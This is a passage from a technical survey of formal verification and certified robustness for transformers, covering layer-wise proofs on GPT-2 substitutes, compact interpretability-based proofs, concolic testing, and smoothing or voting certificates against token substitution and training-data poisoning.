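Ladner and Althoff can handle a real language model because they verify one layer at a time. They study sparse substitute networks, like the one used in circuit tracing. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector that passes between blocks from a small number of active features. They ask how large a substitute's errors can become when synonyms replace words in the prompt.

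To bound the substitute's error, they build a network that subtracts its output from the output it should match, and use a verifier to prove that no coordinate of the difference exceeds a limit δ. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a typical δ below 1. Synonym swaps changed GPT-2's own vectors by similar amounts, so a limit of that size is not small. Both the proven limit and the errors found by attacks rose in later layers, so looser bounds cannot fully explain the rise in the limit.

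Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to make it easier to verify lowered the proven limit by about 90%. The verifier could still guarantee only two or three of the 20 strongest features under synonym swaps. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, since swapping one word for a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

These proofs cover only part of GPT-2. An autoencoder should return its own input, so the query for it contains a ReLU network and no part of GPT-2. Only the transcoder query includes one of GPT-2's GELU layers. The input sets are also incomplete. Ladner and Althoff ran altered sentences through the model and took the convex hull of the vectors that reached each layer, so a combination of synonyms they did not run could produce a vector outside that hull.

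The proposed way to close this gap is to verify each block on a box of inputs and check that its outputs fit inside the next block's box. If the outputs fit at every block, the separate proofs combine into one about the whole model. At layer 6, the box is currently about five times too small.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Bound propagation treats all weights alike. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation of how a model solves its task to shorten the proof of its performance. The study trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, vectors of length 32, and no feed-forward network or normalisation.

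Their theorems give a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. The proof covers exactly the sequences the model can receive, so it avoids the problem of embedding balls.

The head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so each number gets roughly 3.4 times the weight of the one below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, which makes the largest number the most likely output. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths:

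| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that softmax produces a weighted average. Suppose the largest number and the last number in a sequence are fixed. If the model answers correctly whenever the remaining places all hold the same number, it also answers correctly when they hold a mixture. Softmax therefore makes this proof easier, and the proof needs no linear relaxation.

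The third proof bounds parts of the calculation separately, so, like a score box, it allows combinations that no single input can produce. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them. Without that step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

### Where the error enters softmax

The shortest proofs also approximate the scores that go into softmax. The table of scores for all pairs of numbers is a product of four matrices, and nearly all of it follows one pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. The remainder looks like noise. Before the division by √32, a number that is larger by one scores about 7 higher. In a model that Gross and colleagues examine in detail, the noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, so it has little effect.

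This is difficult to prove with little computation, because the exact figure requires multiplying out the matrices. The paper's best shortcut gives a limit of 5.67, which is still less than one step. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four factors gives 43, or about six steps, and a faster method that avoids multiplying the matrices gives 97. The Frobenius norm, another standard matrix measure, gives 2,732, which is far more than the span of about 440 for the whole range from 0 to 63.

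Dividing by √32 reduces a possible error of 97 to 17, but softmax can turn that into a change in the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 30 million. Using this faster method for the scores cuts the guaranteed accuracy to 31.6%.

Gross and colleagues call the problem compounding structureless noise. Small unexplained parts of the matrices mostly cancel in the real model, but without a reason for the cancellation, a proof must assume the worst combination.

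Later work applied the method to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of the same list. Its explanation of these networks led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to judge any causal explanation of a model's mechanism, since a wrong or vague explanation gives a weak bound or a long proof.

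### Running a transformer symbolically

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies symbolic execution directly to transformers. Like Sun and colleagues' concolic tests of ReLU networks, the method picks one branch on an observed path and uses a solver to search for an input that goes the other way. Hong and colleagues rewrote attention in plain Python so that an existing concolic tester could follow it.

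The main branches in attention come from the if-statements that programs use to find the highest score in each row. Programs subtract this score from all the others to keep the exponentials from becoming too large to store. In one example, the inputs are v and 1, with v initially 2. Before scaling, the second token's score for the first is 6v + 6 and its score for itself is 12, so the first token has the higher score, 18 to 12. Reversing this branch requires v < 1. The solver returned v = −3, and the toy classifier's answer changed from class 9 to class 8.

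For the first token, the two scores are 3(v + 1)² and 6(v + 1), so the branch reverses only if v² < 1, a quadratic condition like those in ReLU attention.

Subtracting the same number from every score does not change softmax's output, so both sides of each branch compute the same function. The branch is still a sensible guide for a search, because crossing it changes which token gets the most attention.

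The solver cannot handle symbolic exponentials, so the tester replaces their inputs with the values from the current run. This fixes the attention weights, as in a frozen linear map, so the resulting formulas may be wrong for the new input. Hong and colleagues therefore run the original model on every candidate and count only those that actually change the label.

The tests used three small image transformers with 108,000 to 397,000 parameters and allowed one input value to change. Within 15 minutes per image, the method changed the label of 40 to 54 images out of 100, depending on the model. A search that used only the models' outputs changed 4 to 9. On the two-layer model, trying random values for the same input succeeded in only 1% to 5% of cases, so the solver contributed more than the choice of input did.

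These experiments find failures but prove nothing about the images where no failure was found. They also do not involve language, where a solver would have to choose among the vectors of actual tokens.

### Guarantees without looking inside

Other methods treat the model as a black box, so its activation functions and depth don't matter. The simplest is random sampling. If a model answers n prompts drawn independently from some distribution and never fails, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/n. For a million prompts, the limit is about three in a million. This limit doesn't apply to prompts that an attacker chooses.

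Randomised smoothing can cover chosen prompts by changing the system. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses copies that keep only k of the prompt's N tokens. If an attacker replaces R tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

$$\rho = \binom{N-R}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

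The attack leaves such a copy unchanged. It can therefore lower the probability of the most common answer by at most 1 − ρ, and raise that of another answer by at most the same amount. If the most common answer leads the runner-up by more than 2(1 − ρ), the attack cannot change which answer is most common.

If each copy keeps 10 tokens of a 100-token prompt, the required lead is 0.20 for one replaced token and 0.83 for five. For seven, it exceeds 1, the largest possible lead. If each copy keeps 50 tokens, the method cannot certify even one replacement. The model must therefore work well from fragments of a prompt, which requires special training.

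When every copy keeps the whole prompt, the method certifies nothing. The paper concludes that deterministic language models have zero certified robustness to token substitution, but this is true only of certificates from this method. Bound propagation certifies deterministic models, and a model whose output doesn't depend on its input is robust whether or not it uses random copies.

*CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to synonym swaps. According to the paper, randomly deleting words damages grammar and meaning, and asking a language model for substitutes can introduce unsuitable ones. Its method clusters and filters the altered texts, and calculates the certified distance on the filtered input.

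Voting can also protect against tampering with training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* builds on a method that divides the data into separate parts and trains one model on each. Suppose 70 of 100 models write "2.2g" in an answer and 20 write "2.3g". Changing one training example affects only one model, so it moves at most one vote from the first answer to the second. An attacker must therefore change at least 25 examples to produce a tie.

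All of these guarantees have limits. Sampling covers only a chosen distribution. Smoothing and voting certify a combined system rather than the original model, and they require many runs or many trained models. Smoothing also estimates probabilities from samples, so its certificates hold with high confidence rather than certainty. None of these guarantees explains why the model behaves as it does.

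### Will formal proof scale?

There are reasons to think verification could become practical despite the hardness results. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their undecidability result doesn't rule out incomplete methods. A useful verifier only has to succeed on the models that people build, and developers can train those models to be easier to verify, which is how Ladner and Althoff got the 90% improvement in their autoencoder. They also used AI tools to write code and formalise their proofs in the proof language Lean, which suggests that the human labour involved may fall.

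Understanding how a model works can also avoid computation that grows exponentially with input length. For transformers that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than training GPT-3 took. The proof based on three distinct numbers ran in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

The main objection is that this success depends on an unusually complete explanation of the model. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations of three tokens, which is large but not hopeless. But nobody can explain how a language model writes text as fully as "attend to the largest number and copy it" explains this model. Gross and colleagues accept this point and argue that proving things about networks is hard largely because understanding them is hard.

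However, better explanations might not be enough. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors fail to build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, which could avoid the problem but would not be proof. Exact solvers avoid loose bounds but, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note, do not scale to dense softmax attention.

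The desired property may also be false. No verifier can prove that GPT-2 keeps its prediction under synonym swaps when one swap in five changes it. Ladner and Althoff propose retraining parts of the language model as well as its substitutes. Their results so far concern the substitutes, and they leave open whether the bounds can become tight enough without making the model less capable.

This evidence suggests that proofs about single components and about models designed for verification are more realistic than proofs about existing language models. Proofs about existing models would need tighter bounds, and the models would need to have the property being proved. Even then, a proof of honesty would require a formal definition of honesty.
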